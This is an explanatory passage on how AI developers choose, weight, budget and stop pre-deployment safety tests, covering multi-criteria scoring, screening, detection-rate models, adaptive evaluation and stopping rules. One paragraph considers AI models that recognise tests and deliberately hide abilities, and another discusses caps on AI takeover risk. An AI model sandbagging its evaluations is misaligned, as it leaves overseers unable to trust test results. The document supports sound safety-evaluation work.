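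Equal weights may look neutral, but they value a point of safety at exactly one commercial point. If the developer keeps the other three aims equal and raises the weight on safety, its choice changes twice:

| Value of one safety point, in points of any other aim | Best combination |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.5 | BCD: cyber, coding, safeguards |
| Between 1.5 and 20 | BDE: cyber, safeguards, bias |
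| More than 20 | AB: biology, cyber |

An executive who values a safety point at 2 commercial points and one who values it at 15 can therefore agree on BDE without settling their argument. BCD's original lead is fragile, because BDE also overtakes it if the developer cuts the commercial weight by 15% or raises the legal weight by 30%.

British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, contains a similar reversal. Option A beats option C by 85 to 78.5 when the second of four criteria has 50% of the weight, but C wins by 83 to 82.5 when that criterion has 60%. C scores 40 on the first criterion in an earlier table in the same guidance, but 80 in the later ones. With a score of 40, C would have totalled only 75 under the new weights, and A would have stayed ahead. A mistake in one score can therefore affect the ranking as much as a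 disagreement about values.

Both British guides say it is a mistake to set weights, as people often do, by asking how important each aim is. Safety is very important to someone buying a family car, but it should have little weight if all the cars on the list are about equally safe. The guides recommend swing weighting, in which people compare the step from worst to best on each criterion. In the example, the combinations range from 10 to 17 on safety and from 3 to 16 on the commercial aim. If executives value those two steps equally, seven safety points are worth 13 commercial ones, so each safety point is worth about 1.9 commercial points. If the legal and reputational weights stay equal to the commercial one, the developer should choose BDE, a different plan from the one it would choose with equal weights.

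The zero on each scale also matters when a developer can choose several tests. The Government Analysis Function says that zero must then mean no value, not just the worst option on the list. The lowest reputational score in the example is 4. If the communications team reset it to 0 by subtracting 4 from every test's reputational score, a plan with three tests would lose 12 points and a plan with two would lose only 8. The lead of BCD over AB would shrink from 20 points to 16, although nobody had changed their mind about any test.

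Adding scores also assumes that the aims do not interact. Eisenführ, Weber and Langer (2010) note that a weighted sum is valid only if certain independence conditions hold. The Government Analysis Function suggests checking whether anyone refuses to compare two criteria because "it depends" on a third. If so, adding the scores may not be valid. Double counting can also change the ranking. Suppose two of the coding benchmark's six reputational points come from impressing customers whom the sales team has already counted. Without those points, BCD falls to 59 and ranks below BDE.

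Overlap between tests has a similar effect. The coding benchmark gets its single safety point because it reveals programming skill, which the cyber range probably reveals too. If the developer runs both, that point may add nothing, in which case BCD and BDE tie at 60.

Choosing another method doesn't remove the difficulty. Kujawski's *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis* compares several widely used models on the women's figure skating at the 2002 Winter Olympics, and finds that they can rank the same options differently from the same information. The British government lets analysts use multi-criteria scores to narrow a long list of spending options, but requires a cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis for the final choice. A developer could use weighted scores in the same limited way, to drop weak candidates and find out which disagreements matter.

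### Safety before everything else

Under lexical priority, a developer ranks its aims and compares plans on the first aim. It considers the second aim only if plans tie on the first, as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters match.

Lexical priority suits harms that nobody could repair or compensate for. A company that always puts safety first never has to decide how many sales are worth a death, and its sales staff gain nothing by inflating their forecasts. Outsiders can also predict what it will do. If the company thinks no commercial success could excuse a preventable epidemic, lexical priority expresses that belief better than a large weight on safety does.

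However, when plans have similar safety scores, following the rule can mean losing a lot on the other aims for a small gain in safety. AB scores 17 on safety and BDE scores 16, so a developer who chooses AB gains one safety point and gives up 6 commercial, 5 legal and 9 reputational points. Few people would trust their safety scores enough to be sure that a one-point difference is real.

Lexical priority can also use up the entire budget, because the lower aims get nothing as long as one more safety test promises any benefit. Even with more than ten weeks, a developer that put safety first would not run the coding benchmark until it had 17 weeks, enough for every test. By then the safety team would probably have proposed another safety test, which would also come first.

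The developer could soften the rule by treating small differences in safety as ties. If it accepts any plan within one or two points of the best safety score, and then adds up the scores on the other aims, it picks BDE. With a margin of three points it picks BCD, which also wins with equal weights. Like a weight, the margin affects how much safety counts relative to the other aims, so the developer should set it before seeing which plan it leads to.

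### Minimum requirements first

A constraint is a requirement that a plan must meet before anyone compares it with other plans. Legal duties are constraints, so a developer cannot make up for a missing biology assessment with an excellent cyber test. The British guidance applies the same idea to public policy. Analysts rate each option red, amber or green on each critical success factor, and drop any option with a red rating before they weigh the rest.

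Constraints protect a few essentials and leave the remaining time for other aims, which may never get any under lexical priority. They also prevent a developer from offsetting a serious gap in one area with many small advantages elsewhere.

In the example, requiring the biology trial lowers the best total from 61 to 51. The resulting plan, ACE, matches BCD's safety score of 14 and does worse on every other aim. A developer would not choose it over BCD under any set of positive weights. If the two safety scores mean the same thing, the requirement is foolish.

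Someone who demands a biology trial probably thinks that safety points from different tests mean different things. BCD gets its safety points from cyber and safeguard tests, which may provide no evidence about whether the model could help a novice make a pathogen. Because the single safety column hides that gap, the developer should either score biological and cyber risks separately or keep the trial as a requirement and explain that no other test can replace it.

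A defensible minimum is hard to set. Suppose the rule only requires developers to "test for biological risk", and a one-week automated screen would satisfy it. The developer could then add the screen to BCD, fill exactly ten weeks and keep all 61 points. But if the model did well on the screen, the developer still wouldn't know whether a novice could use its advice in a laboratory. A better minimum would specify what the developer has to find out, and require the trial if the screen can't answer that question.

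Alternatively, the developer could set a minimum safety score without requiring any particular test. If every plan needs at least 15 safety points, the best remaining plan is BDE, which lowers the total by just one point. A minimum of 17 leaves only AB. The developer has to justify the minimum, and a company that wanted a particular answer could choose the minimum that produces it.

Requirements can also conflict. The biology trial, the cyber range and the safeguard test together need 13 weeks, so a developer that has promised all three cannot complete them in ten. The rule doesn't rank the requirements, so the developer has to find more experts, delay the launch or use one of the other rules to decide which promise matters most.

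### The Pareto frontier

A developer can discard some plans without assigning weights to the aims. If one plan is at least as good as another on every aim and better on at least one, nobody who cares about those aims should prefer the weaker plan. The remaining plans form the Pareto frontier.

BCD eliminates both ACE and BCE in this way, and BDE eliminates AD. That leaves AB, BCD, BDE and CDE, each of which is the best available on one aim. The safety and sales teams need to agree only on the scores to accept this list, so the frontier is a good place to start.

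It doesn't tell the developer which of the four to choose. The developer gains 2 safety points and 4 legal points by switching from BCD to BDE but loses 7 commercial points, and someone still has to decide whether that is a good exchange.

The frontier also depends on how the developer defines its aims. If it scores biological safety as a separate aim, ACE and AD return to the frontier, because no plan without the biology trial can match their scores on that aim. Six of the seven combinations are then on the frontier. Each added aim can put more plans on the frontier, so a developer with a dozen aims may be able to rule out almost none.

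### When departments submit rankings

Sometimes a developer has no common scores, only a list from each department in order of preference. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining such rankings into a consistent group ranking can always meet a few reasonable conditions. McComb, Goucher-Lambert and Cagan (2017), in *Impossible by design*, studied the problem for engineering teams and list the conditions as follows:

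- The method works for any set of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's preference between two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- Every option can win under some set of rankings.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Majority voting can fail to produce a consistent ranking. Suppose the safety team ranks the biology trial first, then the safeguard test, then the bias audit. The lawyers prefer safeguards, then bias, then biology. The communications team, worried about a scandal, prefers bias, then biology, then safeguards. Two of the three departments put biology above safeguards, two put safeguards above bias, and two put bias above biology, so whichever test the company picks, a majority would rather run a different one.

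The five-test example produces a milder version of this problem. Suppose four departments rank the four plans on the frontier, each by its own column of scores. BDE beats BCD by two votes to one, with the communications team indifferent, and BCD beats CDE by three to one. A consistent ranking would then put BDE above CDE, but those two plans tie.

Many sets of rankings cause no trouble, so Arrow's theorem does not imply that departments will always get stuck. It also does not rule out a sensible choice based on richer information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* describes how the economist Amartya Sen extended the framework to include the strength of people's preferences. He found that these strengths must be comparable between people as well as measurable.

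For the developer, this means knowing how much a 7 from the lawyers is worth on the safety team's scale. Weights are supposed to provide that comparison, so a weighted sum avoids Arrow's result only if the weights are meaningful. Arrow himself held that comparing different people's utilities "has no meaning", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. Departments can compare their scores more easily than citizens can compare their happiness, because departments can agree on what the scores stand for. McComb and colleagues conclude that once a team agrees on its criteria and how to measure them, the theorem no longer applies.

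Researchers disagree about whether Arrow's theorem also limits one person who is weighing several criteria. McComb and colleagues report that the engineer George Hazelrigg thinks it does, while Scott and Antonsson argue that combining criteria is fundamentally different from combining people's preferences. The philosopher Susan Hurley made a related point about moral values, which is that a moral criterion can rank the same options only one way, whereas a voter can change her mind about them. If so, a method for weighing criteria may not need to handle every conceivable set of rankings. Either way, a developer has more information to use in setting priorities if it asks each department for comparable scores and not just a ranking.

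Voting can still work if the departments' preferences follow a simple pattern. Ordered by safety score, the four plans on the frontier are CDE, BCD, BDE and AB. Each department has a favourite in that order and never prefers a plan further from its favourite to a nearer one on the same side. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting gives a consistent ranking when preferences have a single peak like this and the number of voters is odd. With four departments, ties can prevent a consistent ranking. If the chief executive adds a fifth vote and likes BDE best, BDE beats each of the other three plans.

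Departments may also misreport their rankings. In a Borda count, each department gives four points to its favourite of four plans, three to the next, and so on. Jean-Charles de Borda is said to have told critics who raised the problem of misreporting that his method was meant for honest people. If everyone is honest and the communications team splits its points between the two plans it considers equal, BCD and BDE tie at 11.5. The sales team can break the tie by falsely ranking BDE last, which cuts that plan to 10.5. The safety team can do the same to BCD.

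McComb and colleagues point out that a team member may misreport with good intentions, because she believes her colleagues are about to make a mistake. A safety researcher who fears a disaster has an obvious reason to do so. A developer can make misreporting harder by asking for the evidence behind each score, because evidence is more difficult to fake than a place in a ranking.

### Whether safety can be traded at all

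All these methods except strict lexical priority allow trading some safety for something else, at least above a minimum. Some companies have instead described safety as a limit on what they may do. If OpenAI's rule for models at its High threshold and Anthropic's original promise to pause are read literally, no profit would be large enough to make up for missing safeguards.

One reason to treat safety as a constraint is that the people at risk never agreed to the trade-off and may gain little from it. Another is that pressure to launch can distort the trade-off, because the delay is certain and its cost is easy to calculate, while the harm is uncertain and mostly falls on others. A company that reweighs its aims before every launch may give safety a little less weight each time without ever deciding to make it a lower priority.

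*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, assumes that each developer has a limited willingness or ability to give up usefulness for safety. People who want more safety can then develop techniques that sacrifice less usefulness, which push the Pareto frontier between safety and usefulness outwards, or persuade the developer to give up more usefulness for safety.

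Both would help in the five-test example. If the biology trial could be run in three expert-weeks, the developer could combine it with the coding, safeguard and bias tests, raising the safety score from BCD's 14 to 20. If the developer instead added an eleventh expert-week, it could run every test except the biology trial. That plan would match or beat all the ten-week plans on every aim, so adding a week of staff time might help more than debating the weights at length.

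Redwood Research gives two reasons why a developer might trade safety for usefulness. One is that the developer may be careful but rushed. For example, it may share its critics' values but have a rival a year behind, and believe that being overtaken would be disastrous. In one version of the model, "safety" is the chance that the developer's own AI causes no catastrophe, and "usefulness" is the chance that nobody else causes one. The developer is then weighing one danger against another, and refusing to trade could leave the world less safe. This is the best argument against an absolute constraint. Its weakness, shared with the competitor clauses in company frameworks, is that the developer judges its own rivals.

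Alternatively, the developer may care less about the risks than its critics do, but some of those critics have influence over it. Valuable employees, for instance, might threaten to quit. The developer then accepts changes up to a certain total commercial loss. The employees choose the changes, so they have every reason to pick those that improve safety the most within that limit. In the example, they could ask the developer to replace the coding benchmark with the bias audit, which would lose it 7 commercial points.

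The model breaks down when a company is trying to satisfy people with different beliefs about safety, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. The company will then do whatever satisfies them at the lowest cost. Redwood Research argues that a measure's chances of being adopted may depend more on how easily outsiders can understand and verify it than on how much risk it removes. Constraints have the same problem, since whoever writes the requirement may choose a test that is easy to check but not very informative.

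In theory, a legal cap on the total yearly risk of an AI takeover would combine both approaches, because a developer could meet it in whichever way cost least. Redwood Research doubts this will happen. It expects companies to impose a takeover risk of something like 10% or 20% a year, and thinks that governments which believed such figures would do something far more drastic than argue over the exact cap. If regulators do set a cap, it expects the company's risk assessment to be inaccurate, and considers this a bigger problem than a cap set too high. The essay does not derive those percentages. But a cap works only if somebody can measure the risk, so the worry about inaccurate assessments still makes sense if the true figures are much lower.

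The two sides are closer than they appear. Hardly anyone demands zero risk, since no test could demonstrate it, so anyone who sets a limit has accepted some danger for the benefits. The two sides mainly disagree about whether the developer may move the limit when a launch depends on it.

For severe risks, a limit set in advance is safer than weights because outsiders can check it more easily. They can find out whether a company ran its biology trial, but they cannot easily tell whether it chose its weights honestly. Redwood Research similarly prefers some safety techniques because they still work when a company is not sincerely trying and because outsiders can evaluate them. A developer should therefore decide which severe risks it must investigate before it scores any tests, and use weights only to allocate the remaining time. If this means running the biology trial, the company in the example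 gives up ten points, and it should be able to explain to its own sales team why the trial's answer is worth that much.

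## Dividing a testing budget and deciding when to stop

Once a developer has ranked its tests, it has to decide how many runs and expert hours to give each one. Splitting the effort evenly puts as much work into remote dangers as into close ones. The developer can do better by starting with a few runs and hours per test, then adding more where the early results are worrying. Deciding when to stop is harder because a problem that hasn't appeared in 500 runs might appear in the next one.

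### Screening and escalation

A developer can use screening evaluations to sort its risks in four steps:

1. List the ways the model could cause severe harm, and pair each with a cheap test that is easier than causing the harm itself.
2. Run the cheap tests. Where the model clearly fails, record the result and spend nothing more on that risk for now.
3. Where the model does well, run a harder and more realistic test, and continue up to the most demanding one available.
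4. If the model also does well on the hardest test, assume that it has the dangerous ability and spend the remaining effort on testing safeguards.

Suppose a developer has 40 risks to check, and its model is dangerous in four of them. A full test of one risk takes two expert-weeks, so testing all 40 would take 80. A screening test takes half a day per risk, or four expert-weeks for all 40. If the screen flags 90% of the dangerous cases and 15% of the harmless ones, about nine risks go on to the full test, and the total falls to 22 expert-weeks.

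| Dangers the screen catches | Dangers the full test catches | Dangers found, out of 4 | Expert-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screen | 90% | 3.6 | 80 |
| 90% | 90% | 3.2 | 22 |
| 60% | 90% | 2.2 | 20 |
| 60% | 100% | 2.4 | 20 |

These invented figures assume that the two tests err independently. With the weaker screen, even a perfect full test would find an average of only 2.4 of the four dangers, because the screen misses the rest and the testers never run the full test on them. The weaker screen also makes the programme slightly cheaper and the model look safer, so nobody at the company has an obvious reason to suspect it.

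When screening misses a danger, experts don't examine it and engineers don't build safeguards against it. The system card then lists the risk as low, and the company may use that finding as the baseline for its next model, so one screening error can affect several releases.

The protection that takes the least testing time is a low bar for escalation. If the developer lowers the bar until the screen catches 98% of dangers and flags 40% of harmless cases, it can expect to find 3.5 of the four dangers in about 41 weeks, half the time testing everything would take. It can also run the screen on older models that have already succeeded at the harder test. If any of them fails the screen, the screen is too difficult or measures the wrong thing.

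Random checks help too, but slowly. If the developer fully tests three of the 31 risks that the better screen cleared, it has less than a 4% chance of catching a missed danger at that launch. Over many launches, however, the developer would learn how often the screen fails.

### Spreading tests from mild to severe

A developer has to divide its tests among milder and more severe versions of each risk. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this choice mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place dangers on a scale of severity, which runs from 0 to 10 in their examples. For biological risks, level 5 might mean helping a novice make a known pathogen, and level 10 might mean designing a new one.

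Each AI model has a true level of danger, yₜ, that the testers cannot see. Tests for levels above yₜ always come back negative, because the model cannot do what they require. Below yₜ, the tests around each level y detect that the model is that dangerous at a rate r(y), called their sensitivity. The testers' estimate is the highest level at which any test has detected danger, so it is a lower bound on yₜ.

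Suppose the developer wants to know when a model crosses a threshold y\*. To miss the crossing, every test between y\* and the model's true level has to come back negative. If we cut that stretch of the scale into tiny steps of width dy, the tests in each step miss with probability 1 − r(y)dy. Multiplying the steps together gives

P(miss) = exp(−∫ r(y) dy), with the integral running from y\* to yₜ.

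The integral is the total sensitivity between the threshold and the model's true level. Each extra 0.7 of total sensitivity halves the chance of a miss. A developer needs a total of 2.3 to get that chance down to 10%, and 4.6 to get it down to 1%.

Bova and colleagues set the threshold at 5 and compare a well-funded set of tests with a weaker one. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce the results they report. They assume that danger rises by one level per time step. They define the lag as the average delay before the tests detect the crossing, in cases where they do.

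| Sensitivity of the tests | Chance of a miss by level 10 | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| 2 at every level | under 0.01% | 0.5 |
| 0.5 at every level | 8% | 1.5 |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 9% | just under 0.5 |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 41% | 1.27 |

The last two rows describe a developer that has run out of money or ideas for harder tests. The average lag is shorter in the bottom row than in the second row, even though the testing is worse. This is because the testers now miss some of the crossings they would have caught late, and the average leaves out missed crossings. A developer that reported only its average lag could therefore appear to have improved when its tests had become much less reliable.

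Testers would miss the crossing more often if the threshold moved into the poorly tested range. With a threshold at 8 and a sensitivity of 0.1 above level 6, they would miss it 82% of the time, however good their tests for milder dangers were.

A developer could respond by concentrating its testing on the severe end. If sensitivity is 0.1 up to level 6 and 2 above it, the testers almost always catch the crossing eventually, but about one time step later than with good tests at every level. They also get little warning, since their estimate averages about 1 when the model reaches level 5.

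Another option is to concentrate the tests just above the threshold. A sensitivity of 0.5 from level 5 to level 10 adds up to 2.5. The developer could put all 2.5 between levels 5 and 6, with no tests above 6, and leave the tests below 5 unchanged.

| | Spread over levels 5 to 10 | Packed into levels 5 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a miss when the model is at level 6 | 61% | 8% |
| Chance of a miss when the model is at level 10 | 8% | 8% |
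| Average lag | 1.55 | 0.31 |
| Average estimate for a model at level 10 | 8.0 | 5.5 |

Packing the tests together near the threshold gives a much earlier warning for the same total sensitivity. But the developer can't tell a model that has just crossed the threshold from one at the top of the scale, so it might prepare safeguards against misuse by novices when the model could already help experts design a new pathogen. Packing makes sense if the developer will stop at the threshold whatever lies beyond it, but a developer that plans to add safeguards and continue also needs tests higher up the scale.

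Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current estimate of danger and tests for more severe levels. If a developer tests only near the current estimate, its errors build up because it uses each underestimate to decide where to test next. If it monitors only a distant threshold, it may miss the trend towards that threshold and cut its testing budget because nothing seems to be happening. They also warn that a developer that starts late must spend more in less time to have even a moderate chance of detecting danger.

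The model depends on some strong assumptions. It puts all dangers on a single scale, so it can't represent an AI that is excellent at cyber attacks and poor at biology, or one that becomes dangerous by combining two moderate abilities. It also assumes that tests never raise false alarms, that they miss dangers independently, and that AIs don't deliberately underperform. If two tests each miss 40% of the time and their misses are independent, both should miss 16% of the time. But if they miss because the AI recognises tests and hides its ability, the combined miss rate could stay at 40% however many tests the developer adds.

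Nobody has yet measured r(y) for a real set of tests. Bova and colleagues looked at evaluations by Apollo Research and METR but could not work out the sensitivities from the published results. Developers can therefore use the model to look for gaps in their tests, but not to calculate their chance of missing a danger.

### Shifting runs towards failures

Testers who repeat an agent's tasks can choose which ones to run again as results come in. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, tried this on 70 tasks from the airline section of tau-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers. They weighted each task by the consequences of failure: 5 for an irreversible action, 4 for a change involving payment or confirmation, 3 for other changes and 1 for looking something up.

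Their method uses Thompson sampling, a 1933 technique for choosing among options with uncertain rewards. For each task, the program keeps a probability distribution over the agent's failure rate. Before each run, it draws a random failure rate from each task's distribution, multiplies it by the task's weight, and runs the task with the highest product. It then updates that task's distribution with the result. Tasks with little data have wide distributions, so they sometimes produce a high draw and get another run. The full version also predicts failure rates for untried tasks from features such as whether they involve a payment.

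Maji and Ghose Chowdhury recorded 824 runs by GPT-4o and replayed them 30 times in shuffled order to compare ways of choosing tasks. They scored each method by the total weight of the failed runs it found, divided by the highest total possible with the same number of runs.

| Method | Score with 50 runs | Score with 700 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Equal runs for every task | 24.9% | 81.2% |
| Mostly repeat the tasks that fail most often | 66.5% | 99.9% |
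| The same, weighted by consequence | 82.1% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling with task features | 86.1% | 99.7% |

Equal allocation wasted about a third of its runs on 24 tasks that never failed, while Thompson sampling wasted 2.8% of its first 50 runs. Thompson sampling's advantage shrank as the budget grew. Most of it came from returning to tasks that fail and giving priority to those where failure matters, which a small team could do without special statistics.

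However, the scoring rewards finding the same failure repeatedly. If the agent mishandles the same cancellation ten times, the method gets credit for ten failures. A developer that already knows about a problem learns little from the tenth example, and Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures doesn't necessarily mean finding more kinds of failure.

The method would also neglect rare disasters. Suppose an irreversible action succeeds in all of its first 20 runs. Starting from no information, the program would estimate a failure rate of 1 in 22, which gives a weighted score of 0.23. A harmless lookup that fails half the time scores 0.5, so it would usually get the next run. If the irreversible action fails once in 1,000 attempts, the program will probably move on long before a failure occurs. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a task with few runs is "unexamined", not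 "verified safe". Developers using this method should therefore guarantee a minimum number of runs for every severe scenario and let the program distribute only the rest.

### Stopping a comparison early

Developers often want to find out whether a new version of an agent beats the old one without waiting for the whole benchmark to finish. Huang and Shen (2026) designed a procedure for this in *ParEvalLayer*. The developer first decides how much better the new agent must be, for example 5 percentage points, and which groups of tasks the sample has to cover. The program runs until a chosen share of tasks is complete, then compares the two agents task by task and promotes the new agent, rejects it or abstains.

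To check whether a lead could be luck, the program draws many random samples from the task results it already has. It promotes the new agent only if at least 95% of these samples show the required improvement, and it applies the same standard to a rejection.

Huang and Shen simulated stopping completed public benchmarks early and checked the resulting decisions against the full results. They counted a share of tasks as sufficient if wrong promotions and wrong rejections each stayed within 5% and the program left no more than 25% of comparisons undecided. The table shows the smallest sufficient share for deciding only which agent scored higher.

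| Benchmark | What agents do | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Use everyday apps | 15% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operate a desktop computer | 20% |
| tau-bench | Serve customers | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair software | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | Repair software | Not sufficient at 95% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the program made few mistakes using a quarter of the tasks, but only because it left 94% of comparisons undecided. A developer therefore can't apply the 15% figure from AppWorld to other benchmarks. Even on AppWorld, about a fifth of the comparisons were still undecided at 15%. The tau-bench figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 12 comparisons.

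Running the cheapest tasks first was a bad way to save money. On tau-bench, the cheapest quarter of tasks cost only 11.5% as much as testing the agent on the full set, but never covered the required groups of tasks. With a required improvement of 5 points, a rule that had to give a verdict wrongly rejected the better agent in four out of five cases.

### Ruling out rare harm

The same shortcut would be dangerous in a safety test. Two agents' average scores depend on every task, so a modest sample can show which is better, but a rare harm may not appear in any of the tasks the developer runs. At 15%, the AppWorld comparison uses about 88 tasks. If an agent does something disastrous once in every 1,000 tasks, there is a 92% chance that it won't do so in any of those 88.

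Huang and Shen also define a correct decision as one that agrees with the full benchmark. That is reasonable for choosing a product, but even the full benchmark might not contain the situation that triggers the harm. A sales team can also accept an undecided comparison, since the two agents are probably about equally good, but there could still be a serious danger when a question about pathogens is left undecided.

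Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a clean result provides. If a model produces harmful output at a rate p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To bring that chance below 5%, the developer needs 299 clean trials when p is 1 in 100, 2,995 when p is 1 in 1,000, and about 300,000 when p is 1 in 100,000.

Showing that a model has improved is even harder. Suppose a developer thinks the harm rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or half that. After 520 clean trials, the number of requests in a well-known public set of harmful requests, the developer should still put the chance of the higher rate at about 44%. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the alternative is again half that, even 100,000 clean trials would not halve the odds of the higher rate.

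These numbers matter more when many people use the model. At 10 million requests a day, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 means 100 failures a day. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that finding an input that makes a model fail does not establish how often it fails.

Kaur argues that safety benchmarks can still be useful. If the harm rate in question is 1 in 100, a clean run of 520 trials is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. For rarer harms, the developer gains more from improving the tests than from running more of them. Kaur imagines a team of attackers that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attempt by that team would provide about as much evidence as 4,400 clean benchmark prompts used to tell whether the harm rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000.

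The figures for the team are invented, but they give a developer with a little money left a reason to spend it on experts instead of another 4,000 automated prompts. The developer also has to know how often the experts break safe models. If they break 90% of those too, their failure to break this model is no evidence of whether it is safe.

### A stopping rule from software testing

Software companies had to decide when to stop testing long before AI developers did. In 1988, the statisticians S. R. Dalal and C. L. Mallows worked out a rule for when a company should stop looking for bugs and release its software. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016), a short note with the same title as their paper, explains the rule and tries it on simulated data.

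Suppose each bug has the same small chance μ of turning up on any day of testing. Another day costs f, including the cost of delaying the software's release. Finding a bug before release rather than after saves c. If R bugs remain, the next day of testing should find about μR of them and save cμR. Testing is worth continuing while that exceeds f, so the company should stop when R falls to f/(cμ).

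The company can't see R, but it can estimate it. After t days, testers should have found a share 1 − e^(−μt) of all the bugs. If they have found k, about k/(e^(μt) − 1) remain. Setting this equal to f/(cμ) gives the rule: stop as soon as

k ≤ (f/c) · (e^(μt) − 1)/μ.

In the simulated example, the software starts with 1,250 bugs, and each day testers have about a 2% chance of finding each one. If a day of testing costs as much as five late repairs, the company should stop on day 82, having found 989 bugs and leaving about 261. If a day costs as much as one late repair, the company should test about twice as long and leave roughly 50.

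The rule applies fairly well to the ordinary faults of an AI product. A coding assistant may have hundreds of small weaknesses, such as mishandling an unusual file format, that the company can repair after launch at a predictable cost. The estimates will still be rough, because bugs turn up at different rates and repairing one can create others. Retraining a model to fix one behaviour may also change many others.

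The rule suits severe dangers much less well. Its simple formula works when there are many faults, but a model may have only one dangerous ability or none. If the testers have found nothing, k is zero and under the rule the company should stop on the first day, which would be absurd for a test of whether the model can help make a pathogen. The rule also needs a fixed price for each fault, but the harm from an AI model's faults ranges from a badly formatted table to an epidemic.

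Including the cost of delay can also distort the decision about when to stop testing. *Some Graphical Aids for Deciding When to Stop Testing Software* (1990) counts business lost during testing as a cost of testing. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009) uses a similar cost-based rule and finds that not testing at all is best if delay is expensive enough. A developer racing a competitor could reach that result in good faith, especially if it leaves out harm to people who aren't its customers. At the least, the developer should multiply the cost of failures by how much people will use the model. *A cost-benefit stopping criterion for statistical testing* proposes this for conventional systems, using the number of units deployed and their expected use.

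*AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies a recent version of the rule to image classifiers. People first checked the images the classifier was least sure about. The paper assumed that each check cost $1 and each error found was worth $20, so checking should stop when fewer than 1 image in 20 reveals an error. Across several classifiers and sets of images, this found 65% to 84% of the errors while using 9% to 31% of the full budget, so a company following the rule could miss 16% to 35% of the errors.

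On one set of 10,000 images, the rule missed 251 of 1,196 errors. It estimated the error rate from the last 20 images, so in practice it stopped after 20 in a row without an error, which can easily happen by chance. A stricter rule, which stopped only when there was good statistical evidence that errors had become rare, found 99% of the errors with 60% of the budget. Its net value was also higher, at $17,647 against $16,552, so even a company that cares only about money can lose by stopping at the first run of images without errors.

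### Stopping at a stated level of confidence

For severe risks, a developer can set a limit on the remaining danger and test until it has good evidence that the danger is below that limit. Dalal and Mallows derived such a rule for software in *Buying with Exact Confidence*. The company chooses how many faults it can tolerate and a confidence level, and stops testing when it can guarantee, at that confidence level, that no more faults than this remain. The rule doesn't include what the company loses by delaying release, so competition can't shorten testing unless the company openly changes its limit. But the company has to know how quickly testing uncovers faults, and AI developers rarely do.

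In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) avoid that requirement by asking how likely the next session is to contain a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. Biologists have a similar problem when estimating the chance that the next animal they catch will be a new species. The classic solution, the Good–Turing estimate of 1953, is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of animals caught. If 1,000 test sessions produced 12 kinds of failure that each appeared once, the estimated chance of a new kind in the next session would be about 1.2%.

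An estimate like this can mislead a developer who checks it every day and stops at the first good number, because each check is another chance to stop on a lucky streak. Huang and Shen acknowledge that their comparison rule has this weakness when used on a live test. Li and colleagues instead calculate an upper limit that remains valid however often the developer checks it. After each session, testers record whether the agent failed and whether the failure was new. They can treat a failure as known if an existing fix would have prevented it. They can stop once the upper limit drops below the chosen level.

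This rule is better than the 1988 one for deciding whether a model has undiscovered failures left, but it is slow. Any valid rule needs at least about 3,000 sessions to show with 95% confidence that new failures occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 sessions, even if every session is clean. Li and colleagues reduce the work of checking sessions by having an automated judge label most of them while people verify some of its labels.

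The limit also covers only how often new failures occur, not how bad they are, so a new way to misread a spreadsheet counts as much as a new way to delete a company's records. The test sessions must resemble real use, or differ from it in a way the developer can correct for. A sample of ordinary customers' requests may contain no determined attackers, so the rule works better for accidents than for misuse. For misuse, the developer still needs skilled people to try to break the model.

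If a developer reaches its launch date before its limit, it should record the question as undecided, as Huang and Shen's program does when it abstains, and not report that the tests found no problem. It can delay the launch, add safeguards that would work even if the danger is real, or release the model to fewer people at first. With 1,000 requests a day instead of 10 million, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce about one failure every 100 days, and the developer could keep testing in the meantime.

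## How commercial and reputational aims shape what gets tested

Developers rarely explain why they chose particular tests, so outsiders have to infer their priorities from published results. Those results cover capability far more fully than harm. Among the harms, developers say the most about toxic content, which can quickly embarrass them.

### What developers report about social impact

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined the reports that developers published with 186 models. They also examined 248 later sources, such as research papers and leaderboards, most of them by outsiders. They looked for seven social impacts, including bias, toxic content and pollution, and scored the coverage of each from 0 to 3:

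- 0: no evaluation
- 1: a vague claim, such as "we check for bias"
- 2: a concrete result, with little about how the testers got it
- 3: enough detail about the method for a reader to interpret the result

Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. This comparison exaggerates the difference because developers got a 0 for any topic they ignored, whereas third parties were scored only on topics they had tested. Reuel and colleagues also accepted only peer-reviewed papers from their searches for third-party research, and reviewers normally insist on a description of the method. If we count only the topics that a release report covers, the paper's tables imply an average of about 1.7 for developers, which cuts the gap roughly in half.

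In the study, Anthropic, which publishes long system cards, averaged 0.51 across nine models, below OpenAI at 0.74 and Google at 1.30. xAI scored 0 on every topic for all three of its models. A low score does not mean a company neglects safety in general, because the study leaves out dangers such as biological weapons.

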